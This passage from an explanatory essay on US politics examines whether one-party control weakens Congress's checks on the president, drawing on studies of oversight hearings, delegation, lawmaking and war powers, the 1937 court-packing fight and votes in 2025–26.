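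One example is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination complaints. One of Ronald Reagan's appointees sharply reduced its enforcement without changing any law or formal regulation. Democrats in Congress could do little about it until 1993, when Bill Clinton began appointing his own people to the agencies. A committee could then ask the agency to enforce the law more vigorously, without needing a bill that a minority could filibuster.

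MacDonald and McGrath tested this on hearings from 1947 to 2010. In an average year, a chamber held about 292 days of oversight hearings. When a party had newly gained unified control, a chamber held about 85 more days of hearings than under sustained unified control, a difference equal to 28% of that average. A former committee staff director told them that each hour of hearings took perhaps 100 hours of staff work. At four hours of hearings a day, the extra days would take 34,000 staff hours to prepare.

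The increase was larger when the other party had held the presidency for longer. In the House, the model predicts about 450 hearing days a year after the other party has held the presidency for one term, and more than 625 after twelve years. After a single term, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. But only seven chambers or Congresses in the period qualified as newly unified, so a few unusual ones could change these estimates considerably. One of the seven, the Congress of 1953–54, followed twenty years of Democratic presidents.

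At the level of whole chambers, this burst was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of divided government, and MacDonald and McGrath conclude that oversight can be just as vigorous under unified control. Their other results support that conclusion less. When they looked at individual committees, divided government had the larger effect. In a second dataset, covering hearings about 62 agencies from 1999 to 2011, their coefficients imply that, compared with sustained unified government, there were about 17% more hearing days under newly unified government and about 43% more under divided government. The parties were also most polarized in those years.

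In the second set of data, committees under newly unified government held about 9% more hearings with agencies whose ideological leaning matched the president's than with others. Under divided government, they seem to have preferred neutral or opposed agencies. This fits the idea that committees were looking for agencies willing to cooperate. But MacDonald and McGrath did not classify hearings by whether they concerned the previous administration, and new agency heads may attract more hearings simply because they are new.

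If they are right, their finding makes the hearing counts harder to interpret more than it contradicts Levinson and Pildes. A committee that helps a friendly administration reverse its predecessor's policies is doing useful work, but it isn't restraining the president in office. Counts that include such hearings will understate how much that restraint weakens under unified government.

### The House, the Senate and the staff

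Parker and Dull found an effect of divided government only in the House. The House also generally holds more oversight hearings than the Senate. A House majority can usually act without the minority's support, whereas the Senate's rules give the minority more ways to obstruct. Senators serve six-year terms and represent whole states, which may make partisan investigations less attractive to them.

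Elections seem to be part of the explanation. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* tests this using the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913, which let voters elect senators directly, with the House as a comparison because the amendment did not change its elections. Afterwards the Senate became much more likely to investigate under divided government. This supports Levinson and Pildes's view that elections give members a partisan reason to check a president, but divided government was rare in the decades around 1913, so there are few cases to compare.

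The investigations of Russian interference in the 2016 election show how differently the two chambers can behave. In the spring of 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, Kriner and Schickler complained that infighting was hampering the House inquiry and that the Senate inquiry had only just gained full-time staff. They expected polarization to prevent Congress from keeping the president in check. The House majority ended its inquiry in 2018 over Democratic objections. But the Senate Intelligence Committee, under Republican chairmen, published a five-volume report, with the last volume appearing in August 2020. Their prediction was therefore more accurate for the House than for the Senate.

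Party control also matters only if a committee has enough staff to investigate. Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower reported in *Checks in the Balance* (2022) that a chamber holds more hearings on average when the president is from the other party, but that the difference disappears where committees have few staff. Reynolds and Maehr (2023) discuss this result in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*.

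Changes in committee staffing could hide the effect of party in some counts of investigations. House Republicans, for example, cut committee staff in 1995 as the parties were becoming more hostile. The cuts would reduce the number of investigations, while the hostility would increase it. Kriner and Schickler found that Congress spent fewer days on misconduct hearings after 1990 than in the preceding decades, although divided government remained common and polarization was growing. They attribute part of the decline to members spending more time in their districts and on fundraising.

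### The record since 2019

A more recent comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the president's party, because Democrats held the House from 2019 through 2022, under Donald Trump for the first two years and Joe Biden for the last two. Researchers at the Brookings Institution recorded every House committee hearing and every public committee letter over those four years. Reynolds and Gode reported on the first two years in *Divided Government, Disruptive President*, and Reynolds and Maehr reported on the last two.

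| House oversight of the executive | 2019–20 (divided) | 2021–22 (unified) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight hearings | 405 | 323 |
| Share of all hearings | 22% | 19% |
| Oversight letters | 1,321 | roughly a third as many |
| Share of all committee letters | 63% | 32% |
| Share of oversight witnesses from federal agencies | 43% | 51% |

Oversight hearings fell by about 20%, but committees held fewer hearings of every kind, so oversight's share fell by only three percentage points. By 2022 it was back to its 2019 level of 21%. The change in letters was much larger. A letter can demand documents or testimony from an agency and takes far less effort than a hearing.

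The pandemic distorts both comparisons. Committees held 261 oversight hearings in 2019 but 144 in 2020, when they often could not meet in person. They wrote more letters instead, 780 in 2020 compared with 541 in 2019. Without the pandemic, the drop in hearings under Biden would probably have been larger and the drop in letters smaller. The share of letters that concerned oversight, which the pandemic affected less, fell by half.

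The figures for 2021–22 also include oversight of the previous administration. A House select committee investigated the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol by Trump's supporters, and it sent 82 letters in 2021 that Reynolds and Maehr counted as executive oversight. Without those letters, the House sent about 3.7 oversight letters under Trump for every one under Biden, instead of three. Oversight activity fell in all of the ten policy areas Reynolds and Maehr tracked except defence and foreign policy, which included January 6.

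The fall in hearings doesn't contradict MacDonald and McGrath. By their reasoning, 2021 should have brought a burst of hearings because Democrats had just gained unified control, but they had found little sign of a burst after a one-term presidency. Democrats also had other priorities. Oversight averaged only 10% of the House's monthly hearings in the first half of 2021, when the party was trying to pass its programme. In more than 80% of the months of 2021 and 2022, the Senate held more hearings on nominations than on oversight.

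Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers since January 2025, a period the Brookings counts do not cover because they stop at the end of 2022. Individual investigations are a poorer guide than a count would be, but they suggest that some of the same patterns persist. The House Oversight Committee spent much of 2025 on retrospective oversight, investigating Biden's health in office and his staff's use of an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature.

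The same committee also sought records from the current administration. In July 2025 three Republicans on one of its subcommittees joined the Democrats in voting to subpoena the Justice Department for its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The motion passed 8 to 2, and the committee's chairman issued the subpoena in August. The panel was small and several members were absent, so a few defectors were enough to pass the motion, much as in the 13-to-12 committee described earlier. Comparing the current Congress with those of 2019–22 would require counting its letters and hearings in the same way until it ends in January 2027.

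### What an investigation costs a president

Most investigations do not produce a law or remove anyone from office, and the fact that Congress holds fewer of them under unified government would matter little if they had no other effect. The best evidence that they hurt the president politically is Kriner and Schickler's 2014 article. Kriner and Schickler compared the president's approval rating with the number of hearing days each month, using 3,507 hearings between 1953 and 2006 in which a committee examined specific allegations of misconduct in the executive branch.

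Increasing such hearings from zero to 20 days a month lowered approval by about 2.5 percentage points. Twenty days is more than twice the average, which Kriner and Schickler put at just over 9 days a month in a shorter account of the work. The effect was about as large as that of a similarly unusual fall in consumer confidence. Kriner and Schickler also found 9,761 oversight hearings without allegations of misconduct, and these had no detectable effect on approval.

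The 2.5 points are the effect within one month, and in their model approval in one month carries over strongly into the next. The monthly effect is 0.13 points for each hearing day, and 86% of any change persists a month later. Six straight months with 20 hearing days each would therefore lower approval by about 11 points:

0.13 × 20 × (1 + 0.86 + 0.86² + … + 0.86⁵) ≈ 11

This is an extrapolation, because few presidents have faced hearings at that pace for so long. But it helps explain why a president would fear a long investigation more than a bad week.

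Unpopular presidents attract investigations, so hearings would correlate with low approval even if they did no harm. To separate the effect of hearings, Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress was in session. Congress holds more hearings when it is in session, and they argued that the calendar has no other reason to affect approval. That is plausible but not certain, since members in Washington also fight the president publicly over bills and budgets, which could also affect his approval.

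They supported the result with an experiment in April 2011, when Democrats held the Senate and Republicans the House. They recruited 1,167 American adults online, who were younger and more Democratic than the country as a whole, and showed them versions of a news story about Barack Obama's greenhouse gas rules. One group read only that the rules were coming. Others also read that Obama had allegedly abused his powers, with the source of the charge varying between versions.

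| Source of the allegation | Approval of Obama |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 48% |
| "Some political observers" | 47% |
| Republican House committee investigating | about 5.5 points below control |
| Democratic Senate committee investigating | about 8 points below control |

The charge did Obama almost no harm until a congressional committee investigated it, and it seems to have hurt him most when his own party controlled the committee. The difference between the effects of the Democratic and Republican committees was only borderline significant, but of the two investigations, Democratic respondents reacted only to the Democratic one. People apparently find an accusation more credible when the accuser has something to lose by making it.

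The monthly data also support this conclusion, though less strongly. Hearings lowered the president's approval about as much under unified government as under divided government. So when Congress investigates a president of its own party, the investigation lowers his approval at least as much as one led by his opponents. His party's leaders also have a good reason to prevent such an investigation, because his lower approval hurts them too.

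Approval ratings probably don't capture all of the effect. A president who expects hostile committees may avoid conduct they would investigate. Divided government could then lead to better behaviour and fewer scandals, and the number of hearings would understate how much Congress was restraining him, because nobody can count the misconduct he decided against.

### More oversight and better oversight

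Congress can hold more hearings without investigating the right things. In 2005 the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman complained that the House Armed Services Committee, under Republican control, had taken only five hours of testimony on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, compared with the 140 hours House committees had spent on whether Bill Clinton misused the White House Christmas card list. Waxman picked the examples to embarrass Republicans, but they suggest that party loyalty can produce too much oversight as well as too little. After reviewing the Bush and Obama years, Parker came to a similar view that majorities launch "fishing" expeditions against opposing presidents and protect friendly ones.

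If he is right, some of the extra investigations under divided government have little value, and a fall in their number is a smaller loss than it looks. But too little scrutiny of a war is a much more serious failure than too much scrutiny of a mailing list. Kriner's *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?* (2009) identified the majority's partisan incentives as the most important barrier to sustained oversight of the Iraq war.

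The quality of oversight is hard to measure. Carl Levin, a former Democratic senator, and Elise Bean, who worked for him on investigations, proposed some tests, including whether an inquiry deals with matters the public cares about and whether both parties take part. Reynolds and Gode applied these two tests to the House of 2019–20. Topics that more people had named as the country's biggest problem got somewhat more oversight, with correlations of 0.43 in 2019 and 0.32 in 2020. But senior members of both parties signed only 74 of the oversight letters, about 6%, and a third of those came from one committee, Energy and Commerce.

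On the first test, unified government did not do clearly worse. In 2021 defence and foreign policy got the most attention, largely because of January 6, while health care, the public's main concern, came third. In 2022 the correlation was 0.35 in the House, close to the earlier figures, and 0.66 in the Senate.

Agency witnesses may be easier to get under unified government, as their larger share in 2021–22 suggests. Several Trump officials refused to appear before House committees in 2019 and 2020. The House Ways and Means Committee asked for Trump's tax returns in April 2019 but could not release them until December 2022, shortly before Democrats lost control of the House. Congress has more reason to ask hard questions under divided government, but the administration is also more likely to benefit from delaying its answers until the next election.

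Paul Light studied the most significant federal investigations since 1945 and distinguished "fire alarm" inquiries, which respond to events such as a scandal or disaster, from routine "police patrols". Congress and presidents launched 20 fire-alarm investigations before Watergate and 35 after, while the number of patrols held roughly steady. Brookings (2016) suggests that divided government, along with the term limits on House chairmen, may have reduced members' skill and interest in patrols. A party that mostly wants to damage a president has little reason to examine an agency's procedures patiently.

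Light nevertheless judged that investigations had become better as well as more numerous since Watergate. Government Executive's *Does Divided Government Hinder or Help Federal Investigations?* (2013) reports that he ranked the 1975 inquiry into abuses by the intelligence agencies among the five with the greatest impact, and the 1974 inquiry into Gerald Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon among those with the least. Both took place under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, so divided government produced investigations at both ends of his ranking.

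The January 6 committee took testimony about a president who had already left office. It published a report of more than 800 pages and the transcripts of 271 witness interviews, but did not persuade the country to agree on the facts. It reported spending about $11.8 million in 2022, while other House committees averaged $8.3 million. Two of its nine members were Republicans, and a senior staff member credited one of them, Liz Cheney, with making several Republican witnesses willing to talk.

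## Does one-party control loosen Congress's other checks?

Congress can embarrass a president with hearings, but it can also stop him by refusing to pass his bills, writing limits on his agencies into law, or denying him approval and money for a war. The incentives that discourage members of his party from investigating him could also make them less willing to use these powers. Much of the best-known research on this question uses data that end by 2000, so it is more informative about the looser parties of the postwar decades than about today's.

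### Lawmaking

Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* found about as many big investigations under unified as under divided government, but it is better known for a similar finding about laws. Mayhew was testing the complaint, which Lowi also made, that divided government leaves the country unable to act. To identify the important laws of 1947 to 1990, he first read journalists' end-of-session articles about what Congress had achieved. He then read policy specialists' retrospective accounts of the laws in their fields, which he used for laws passed through 1986. He identified 267 laws in all, and Congress passed an average of 12.8 of them per two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government.

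Critics mostly accepted the list but doubted that all 267 laws belonged in the same count. In *Divided We Govern? A Reassessment* (1993), Sean Kelly kept only the laws that both the journalists and the later specialists had judged important. Congress passed about nine of these per term under unified government and about six under divided government. John Coleman, in *Unified Government, Divided Government, and Party Responsiveness* (1999), tried several definitions of an important law. He also found that under unified government Congress passed more important laws and policy followed changes in public opinion more closely.

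The definition probably matters because a journalist summing up a session with few major laws still has to fill the article, and will include laws they would leave out in a busier year. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* avoids this problem by sorting all 17,663 public laws of those years into four levels of significance. Divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30%, made no real difference to laws one level down, and increased the number of trivial ones. Mayhew's count had combined levels that respond differently to divided government. The 30% figure relies on how people judged the laws at the time, and historians sometimes judge them differently.

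Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer (2018) extended the count of significant acts back to 1789. Congress passed about one more significant act per term under unified government than under divided government in the nineteenth century, and four more in the twentieth. Schneer said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns* that party control had little effect on the total number of laws. Party control also doesn't explain the long-run trends. Richard Nixon had far more success with a Democratic Congress in 1969 than William McKinley had with a Republican one in 1897.

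More cohesive parties should widen the difference between unified and divided government. Farhang (2021) points out that under unified government a cohesive party may pass more laws, however far it is from the opposition, if it has enough seats to pass them without the other side's votes. Under divided government it has to compromise with an opposition whose positions are now further from its own.

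Majorities seldom have enough seats to pass bills alone. James Curry and Frances Lee's *The Limits of Party* (2020) tracks the priorities that majority parties in Congress set from 1985 to 2018. The majorities failed on roughly half of them and did only modestly better under unified government. When they succeeded, they usually had substantial support from the minority. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and members of the majority often disagree about the details. A president's party may therefore want to pass his programme but be unable to, so unified government in the United States is considerably weaker than a parliamentary majority.

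Even a careful count of laws is a poor measure of whether Congress is checking the president. Mayhew's list has 22 laws for 1965–66 and 22 for 1973–74, both under Democratic Congresses, but Congress used more of its lawmaking to restrain the president in 1973–74. In 1965–66 it created Medicare and passed much of the rest of Lyndon Johnson's programme. In 1973 it passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto, requiring presidents to withdraw forces from hostilities after about 60 days unless Congress approves. In 1974 it restricted the president's power to withhold money that Congress had appropriated.

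A count of laws also leaves out bills that failed, even though blocking bills is one of the most common checks. Edwards, Barrett and Peake (1997) studied important bills that failed as well as those that passed, and found that under divided government, presidents opposed important bills more often and more of those bills failed. Much of the extra checking may therefore come from the president, who can block an opposing Congress's bills with a veto or the threat of one.

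### Delegation

Laws also determine how much freedom the president and his agencies have. Congress can write the details itself, as when it sets a tax rate, or leave them to an agency, as when it tells one to set reasonable safety standards. The political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran compare this to a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. Writing detailed laws takes time and expertise, while a broad grant of power risks an outcome members dislike. That risk is smaller when the president, who appoints the heads of most agencies, belongs to their party, so in theory they will give him more discretion.

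Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, tested this on 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992, most of them from Mayhew's list. Using summaries of each law in *Congressional Quarterly*, they calculated the share of its main provisions that gave discretion to the executive, *r*. They then checked which of 14 kinds of constraint it contained, such as an expiry date, a spending limit, a reporting requirement or a procedure for appealing an agency's decision. If a law contains *k* of the 14, its discretion score is:

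*d* = *r* − *r* × *k*/14 = *r*(1 − *k*/14)

Three invented laws with 40 provisions each show how this works.

| Law | Provisions that delegate | Kinds of constraint | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| C | 24 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Law C delegates authority in twice as many provisions as law A but scores only slightly higher, because it has more constraints. The score gives every provision equal weight, so permission to draft soldiers counts the same as permission to design a form. A single reporting requirement also counts as much as a dozen.

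The average law scored 18%. Only nine scored above 50%, and 25 gave the executive no discretion, including the tax cut of 1981, which had 80 major provisions. Congress likes to control taxes itself because it can use tax breaks to reward supporters. It gave the executive much more discretion in defence, health and environmental policy, where Epstein and O'Halloran think mistakes bring more blame than successes bring credit.

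Under divided government, laws gave the executive about 4 percentage points less discretion, or about a fifth of the average discretion score, after adjusting for the leanings of the committee that wrote the law and the complexity of the subject. The average law delegated 28% of its provisions and contained between four and five of the constraints, so a 4-point drop is like adding two more constraints to it.

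Some of this difference may be due to the era. Seven of the nine unified terms in the data came before 1969, and discretion declined over the whole period, mainly because Congress added constraints. The regression doesn't control for that trend. During Jimmy Carter's four years, Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress but still gave the executive unusually little discretion, which fits the trend better than the theory.

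Epstein and O'Halloran's book on the same research, *Delegating Powers* (1999), includes tests that are less exposed to this problem. It reports support for two predictions: that members vote for delegation more often when the president belongs to their party, and that under divided government Congress gives power to officials further from the president's control, such as independent commissions.

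They do not think Congress is neglecting its duties when it gives regulators more discretion under unified government. They argue that if members of Congress and an airline regulator want the same thing, detailed instructions may only force the regulator to adopt a rule that nobody wanted. This defence is reasonable while the regulator stays in office, but the next president may appoint one with other goals.

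A majority that expects to lose the presidency therefore has a partisan reason to limit it in advance. Suppose Congress gives agencies discretion for ten years, and a party gains 3 units of benefit each year it holds the presidency and loses 3 each year its opponents do. A party that expects to hold the presidency for seven of those years gains 7 × 3 − 3 × 3 = 12 overall. If it expects to hold it for only three, it loses 12, so it is better off limiting the agencies now, even though its own president is still running them.

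The usual example is the Administrative Procedure Act of June 1946. It required most agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments before adopting them, and set standards for courts reviewing their decisions. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, as they had since 1933. Franklin Roosevelt had vetoed a stricter bill in 1940, but Harry Truman signed this one.

In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue that Democrats changed their minds because they expected to lose the presidency in 1948. By 1946, Roosevelt's appointees ran the agencies and filled the courts, so slower procedures and judicial review would make it harder for a Republican president to undo New Deal policies. Democrats did lose both chambers of Congress in November 1946, but Truman won in 1948 and no Republican became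 president until 1953.

This explains why New Deal Democrats stopped resisting such a law better than it explains why everyone else supported it. No member cast a recorded vote against the act. By the same logic, Republicans who expected to win the presidency should have wanted agencies they could redirect quickly. But they and many southern Democrats had been trying to restrain the New Deal agencies for a decade and may not have wanted to wait for an election. The act could simply have been a compromise between them and the New Deal Democrats.

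The same Congress passed the Legislative Reorganization Act less than two months later. If Democrats expected a Republican president, stronger committees would have helped their party, so the act is somewhat weaker evidence of loyalty to Congress than it first appears. The presidency also changed party in 2017, 2021 and 2025, which should make recent majorities cautious about what they give their own presidents. It would be worth testing whether they have been.

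Researchers have been slow to test such ideas, largely because discretion is hard to measure, as Bolton and Thrower observe. It is hard even to determine how many laws delegate authority. Epstein and O'Halloran found no delegation in about a tenth of the laws they studied, whereas Pamela Clouser McCann and Charles Shipan more recently estimated that over 99% of major laws delegate something. Epstein and O'Halloran worked from summaries, which may have left out minor delegations.

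A president who gets less discretion from Congress can also do more on his own authority. *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism* examines presidential orders from 1946 to 2020 and finds that presidents issued more directives under divided government. They also shifted from executive orders and proclamations to less visible instruments, such as memoranda, which earlier counts of executive orders alone would have left out. The finding suggests that presidents use directives to regain some of the discretion Congress withholds by statute, though more directives do not necessarily mean more important ones.

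### War

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have sent forces into combat many times without a vote. For a long time, most research on when presidents use force assumed that Congress was irrelevant. Howell and Pevehouse, in *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force* (2005), counted how often presidents used force in each of the 224 quarters from 1945 to 2000. Major uses of force were more frequent when the president's party was stronger in Congress, but minor ones were not.

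One of their measures of party strength also takes cohesion into account. It multiplies each party's share of seats by how often its members vote together, then subtracts the opposition's result from that of the president's party. If the president's party has 55% of the seats, the opposition has 45%, and each party's members vote together 90% of the time, the score is 49.5 − 40.5 = 9. If cohesion in the president's party falls to 70%, the score drops to 38.5 − 40.5 = −2, although the party still has the majority. This measure fits Levinson and Pildes's argument about cohesion better than a simple comparison of unified and divided government does.

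A quarter may pass without military action because nothing happened abroad to prompt it. Howell and Pevehouse's book *While Dangers Gather* (2007) therefore starts with foreign events that might have led a president to use force. It finds that presidents were less likely to respond with force, and slower when they did, if their opponents were stronger in Congress. The difference was greatest for large deployments to places of less strategic importance. That makes sense, because few members of either party would object to defending a close ally, and a small operation may be over before anyone can organise opposition to it.

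Congress can influence these decisions without holding a vote. Members can hold hearings, threaten to cut funding and criticise the plan in the press, which helps a president estimate how they will respond if the operation goes badly. Members of his own party have less reason to make him fear their response.

The largest wars provide little evidence either way. Truman entered Korea and Johnson escalated in Vietnam under unified government, but Congress approved the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Afghanistan under divided government. In October 2002, when Democrats controlled the Senate, Congress also authorised the invasion of Iraq, and 29 of the 50 Democratic senators voted for it. Dwight Eisenhower's party held both chambers in 1954, but he stayed out of the French war in Indochina after congressional leaders refused to commit themselves without allied support. The pattern Howell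 and Pevehouse found has to come mostly from smaller operations.

Foreign governments complicate the comparison because they follow American politics. In an essay for Lawfare, a website on national security law, Patrick Hulme writes that adversaries regularly judge what the United States will do by the mood in Congress. If they take more risks when Congress looks hostile to the president, divided government will produce more crises as well as make the president more reluctant to act. But if they expect a president whom Congress has blocked at home to look for success abroad, they may be more careful. How often a president uses force depends partly on these reactions, which are hard to separate from Congress's direct influence on him.

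Hulme's *War and Responsibility* (2025) offers newer evidence that Congress matters, though it does not repeat Howell and Pevehouse's test of party strength. Hulme notes that for seven decades after Korea, presidents started full-scale wars only with formal authorisation from Congress, but almost always acted alone in smaller operations. He argues that a president who starts a large war without a vote takes all the blame if it fails, so he wants members of Congress to share the responsibility. He can manage a small operation without them, and members who favour it would rather let him act alone than go on record.

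Hulme measured the sentiment of congressional floor speeches during nearly 200 postwar crises. When presidents acted without authorisation, most members who spoke usually supported the action. Presidents acted against congressional sentiment mainly in isolated strikes and deployments without combat, where few American lives were at risk.

Hulme takes this as evidence that presidents pay attention to Congress, and sometimes they surely do. But members of a president's party who follow his lead would also give supportive speeches. If he decides on an intervention and his party then defends it, the speeches will match the decision even though Congress restrained no one. This ambiguity is worst under unified government, when the president's allies are the majority. Formal votes, such as those on war and tariffs in 2025 and 2026, at least make members of his party publicly support or oppose him.

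### Comparing the evidence

The evidence that one-party control loosens a check is strongest for delegation. Congress writes limits on agencies into law, where researchers can read them, and the votes of individual members show the same pattern as the overall comparison. But the 4-point difference is modest and could shrink with a proper control for the era.

On war, Howell and Pevehouse found a similar pattern in two kinds of data, but they had to infer Congress's influence partly from military operations that presidents never launched, and their figures end in 2000.

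Lawmaking comes last, even though researchers have studied it the most. They have shown fairly convincingly that Congress passes more landmark laws under unified government. To learn whether Congress also checks the president less, they would have to sort those laws, along with the bills that failed, by whether they restrain or help him.

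## When does the president's own party resist him?

In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and they had promised for seven years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. The House passed a replacement in May by 217 votes to 213. In July the Senate voted down a much narrower bill, 51 to 49, because Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain joined the Democrats. Conservatives wanted to repeal the whole law, while moderate Republicans wanted to protect people who had gained coverage under it. By December the party could agree only to abolish the penalty for going without insurance.

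A count of enacted laws does not include this failure. *Own-party resistance*, open opposition to a president by members of his own party in Congress, is hard to fit into either account of the separation of powers. Madison expected members to resist in defence of their branch, while Levinson and Pildes expect members of the president's party mostly not to resist.

Elinson (2023) argues in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* that conflict within the parties protects the constitutional system from some of the damage that conflict between them would cause. When a president's party is divided, it often fails to pass his programme even with full control of Congress. But a divided party is also poor at opposing a president from the other party, because its members can't agree on how to limit him. In an earlier version of the argument, Elinson drew on the impeachments of Bill Clinton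 and Donald Trump and on attempts to change immigration, healthcare and Social Security law.

The Clinton impeachment shows how a divided opposition can fail. Republicans held 55 Senate seats in February 1999 and needed 67 votes to remove him. Ten of them voted to acquit him of perjury and five of obstructing justice, so neither charge won even a simple majority. George W. Bush, by contrast, had a party with the votes to help him in 2005, when he made private Social Security accounts his main domestic proposal. Republican leaders never brought the plan to a floor vote in either chamber.

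These cases support Elinson's claim that party control alone is a poor guide to what a president can get from Congress. They are weaker evidence that Congress restrains the executive. When the Social Security plan failed, Bush didn't get the law he wanted, but he kept all his existing powers. A president who relies on orders, emergency declarations and military force can proceed as long as Congress doesn't act, and a divided party is unlikely to act.

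Elinson also objects to treating partisanship as a fixed part of an official's identity. He sees it as a product of rules and procedures that let members work together or act independently. In the invented subpoena vote, the House member lost 3 in party support by opposing her own president. Elinson asks what makes that loss 3 instead of 0.1, including who can run in a primary and who can pay for a campaign. He would therefore treat court decisions on candidate selection and campaign finance as part of the law of separated powers.

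### The plan to enlarge the Supreme Court

Franklin Roosevelt won all but two states in 1936, and the election left Democrats with 75 of the 96 Senate seats. But the Supreme Court had struck down much of the New Deal, his programme of economic recovery and reform. On February 5, 1937, he asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for each one who had reached 70 without retiring. Six had, so he could have enlarged the Court from nine to fifteen at once.

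Neither chamber voted on passing the court-packing bill. Cushman (2013), in *The Court-Packing Plan as Symptom, Casualty, and Cause of Gridlock*, attributes this largely to congressional committees and the Senate filibuster. Democrats controlled the committees, and many of the senators preparing to filibuster were Democrats too.

Roosevelt announced the plan without consulting the leaders in Congress. Hatton Sumners, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, opposed it from the first day, and a comfortable majority of his committee soon joined him. The House could have taken the bill away from the committee with a petition signed by 218 members, or with a two-thirds vote to suspend the rules. The Democratic Speaker and majority leader refused to try either. They persuaded Roosevelt to start in the Senate, where members faced election less often and the White House had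 less influence over them.

An informal poll of senators in February found 32 in favour of the bill, 28 against and 35 uncommitted, according to *The Other "Switch in Time"* (Braga, 2019). Henry Ashurst of Arizona, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly supported the bill but privately helped to delay it. He refused to limit hearings to two weeks for each side, as the administration wanted. Opponents questioned the administration's witnesses at such length that it stopped calling them after two weeks. The opponents then called about seventy witnesses of their own.

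Delay helped the bill's opponents because a filibuster works best late in a session, when senators want to go home. At the time, ending debate took two-thirds of the Senate, so 33 senators could keep it going. Around the end of February, one Democratic opponent already counted 42 votes against the bill. Only 21 senators were not Democrats, so if his count was right, at least half of those votes came from Roosevelt's party.

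On May 18 the committee voted 10 to 8 against the bill, and seven of the ten were Democrats. In its June report, the committee called the plan an "utterly dangerous abandonment of constitutional principle". Roosevelt then accepted a weaker version, under which he could add one justice a year for each sitting justice over 75. Joseph Robinson, the Senate majority leader, thought he had a narrow majority for it when debate began on July 6. But more than forty senators were ready to speak against it, in groups of five that would each hold the floor for 24 hours. They had also prepared 125 amendments to prolong the debate.

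On July 13, Sumners told more than 300 House members that his committee would not release a court bill even if the Senate passed one, and they gave him a standing ovation. Robinson died that night or early the next morning. On July 22 the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee. According to Time's *National Affairs*, the bill's opponents insisted on attaching the remaining minor reforms to a bill the House had already passed, so that Roosevelt's supporters there could not restore the original plan.

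Historians disagree about why he lost. A common explanation is that the Court made the plan unnecessary by upholding a state minimum wage in March, the Wagner Act on labour relations in April and the Social Security Act in May. Willis Van Devanter, one of the older conservative justices, also announced his retirement on the day of the committee vote. Braga finds that unions lost interest after the Wagner Act survived, while lawyers kept opposing the plan and shifted the argument from judicial efficiency to the rule of law.

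The Court's change of direction was probably not the main cause, because opponents apparently had more than the 33 votes they needed for a filibuster before any of these rulings. The rulings more likely left few Democrats wanting to fight for a bill that was already in trouble. Cushman cites several historians who think the original plan never had much chance.

It's harder to say what the defeat shows about Madison's theory. Congress sets the size of the Supreme Court by statute, and the plan took no power from Congress. The senators who stopped it were defending a different branch, which Madison's mechanism doesn't require. Some surely acted on constitutional principle. Others disliked the New Deal, resented Roosevelt's secrecy or worried about voters, who never gave the plan majority support in the polls Cushman reviewed.

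The defeat better fits the version of the party account that allows for weak parties. Sumners and Ashurst owed their chairmanships to seniority, so Roosevelt could not take them away. Southern Democrats faced little Republican competition at home, so their seats didn't depend on his success. In 1938 Roosevelt campaigned against several of his Democratic opponents in their primaries, and nearly all of them won. The court fight also brought conservative Democrats closer to Republicans, and their coalition later supported investigations of New Deal agencies.

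### Money, tariffs and war since January 2025

Republicans in 2025 were far more cohesive than Democrats in 1937, but they had much smaller majorities. They began with 53 Senate seats and about 220 in the House. Trump could not legally run again, and he claimed unusually broad power to act without Congress. If party cohesion stops members of Congress from defending their own branch's power, that should have been easy to see in this period.

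The table lists some of the main votes on spending, tariffs and military force up to the first week of the war with Iran in 2026. A vote counts as "against Trump" if it was for restricting him or against a cut he requested.

| Date | Chamber and question | Result | Republicans against Trump | Democrats with Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, 2025 | Senate: end Canada tariff emergency | 51–48, passed | 4 | 0 |
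| April 30, 2025 | Senate: end worldwide tariff emergency | 49–49, failed | 3 | 0 |
| June 27, 2025 | Senate: limit force against Iran | 47–53, failed | 1 | 1 |
| July 17, 2025 | Senate: cancel $9 billion of spending | 51–48, passed | 2 | 0 |
| July 18, 2025 | House: cancel $9 billion of spending | 216–213, passed | 2 | 0 |
| October 28, 2025 | Senate: end Brazil tariff emergency | 52–48, passed | 5 | 0 |
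| October 30, 2025 | Senate: end worldwide tariff emergency | 51–47, passed | 4 | 0 |
| November 6, 2025 | Senate: limit force against Venezuela | 49–51, failed | 2 | 0 |
| January 8, 2026 | Senate: take up a Venezuela resolution | 52–47, passed | 5 | 0 |
| January 14, 2026 | Senate: set that resolution aside | 51–50, passed | 3 | 0 |
| January 22, 2026 | House: limit force against Venezuela | 215–215, failed | 2 | 0 |
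| February 11, 2026 | House: end Canada tariff emergency | 219–211, passed | 6 | 1 |
| March 4, 2026 | Senate: limit force against Iran | 47–53, failed | 1 | 1 |
| March 5, 2026 | House: limit force against Iran | 212–219, failed | 2 | 4 |

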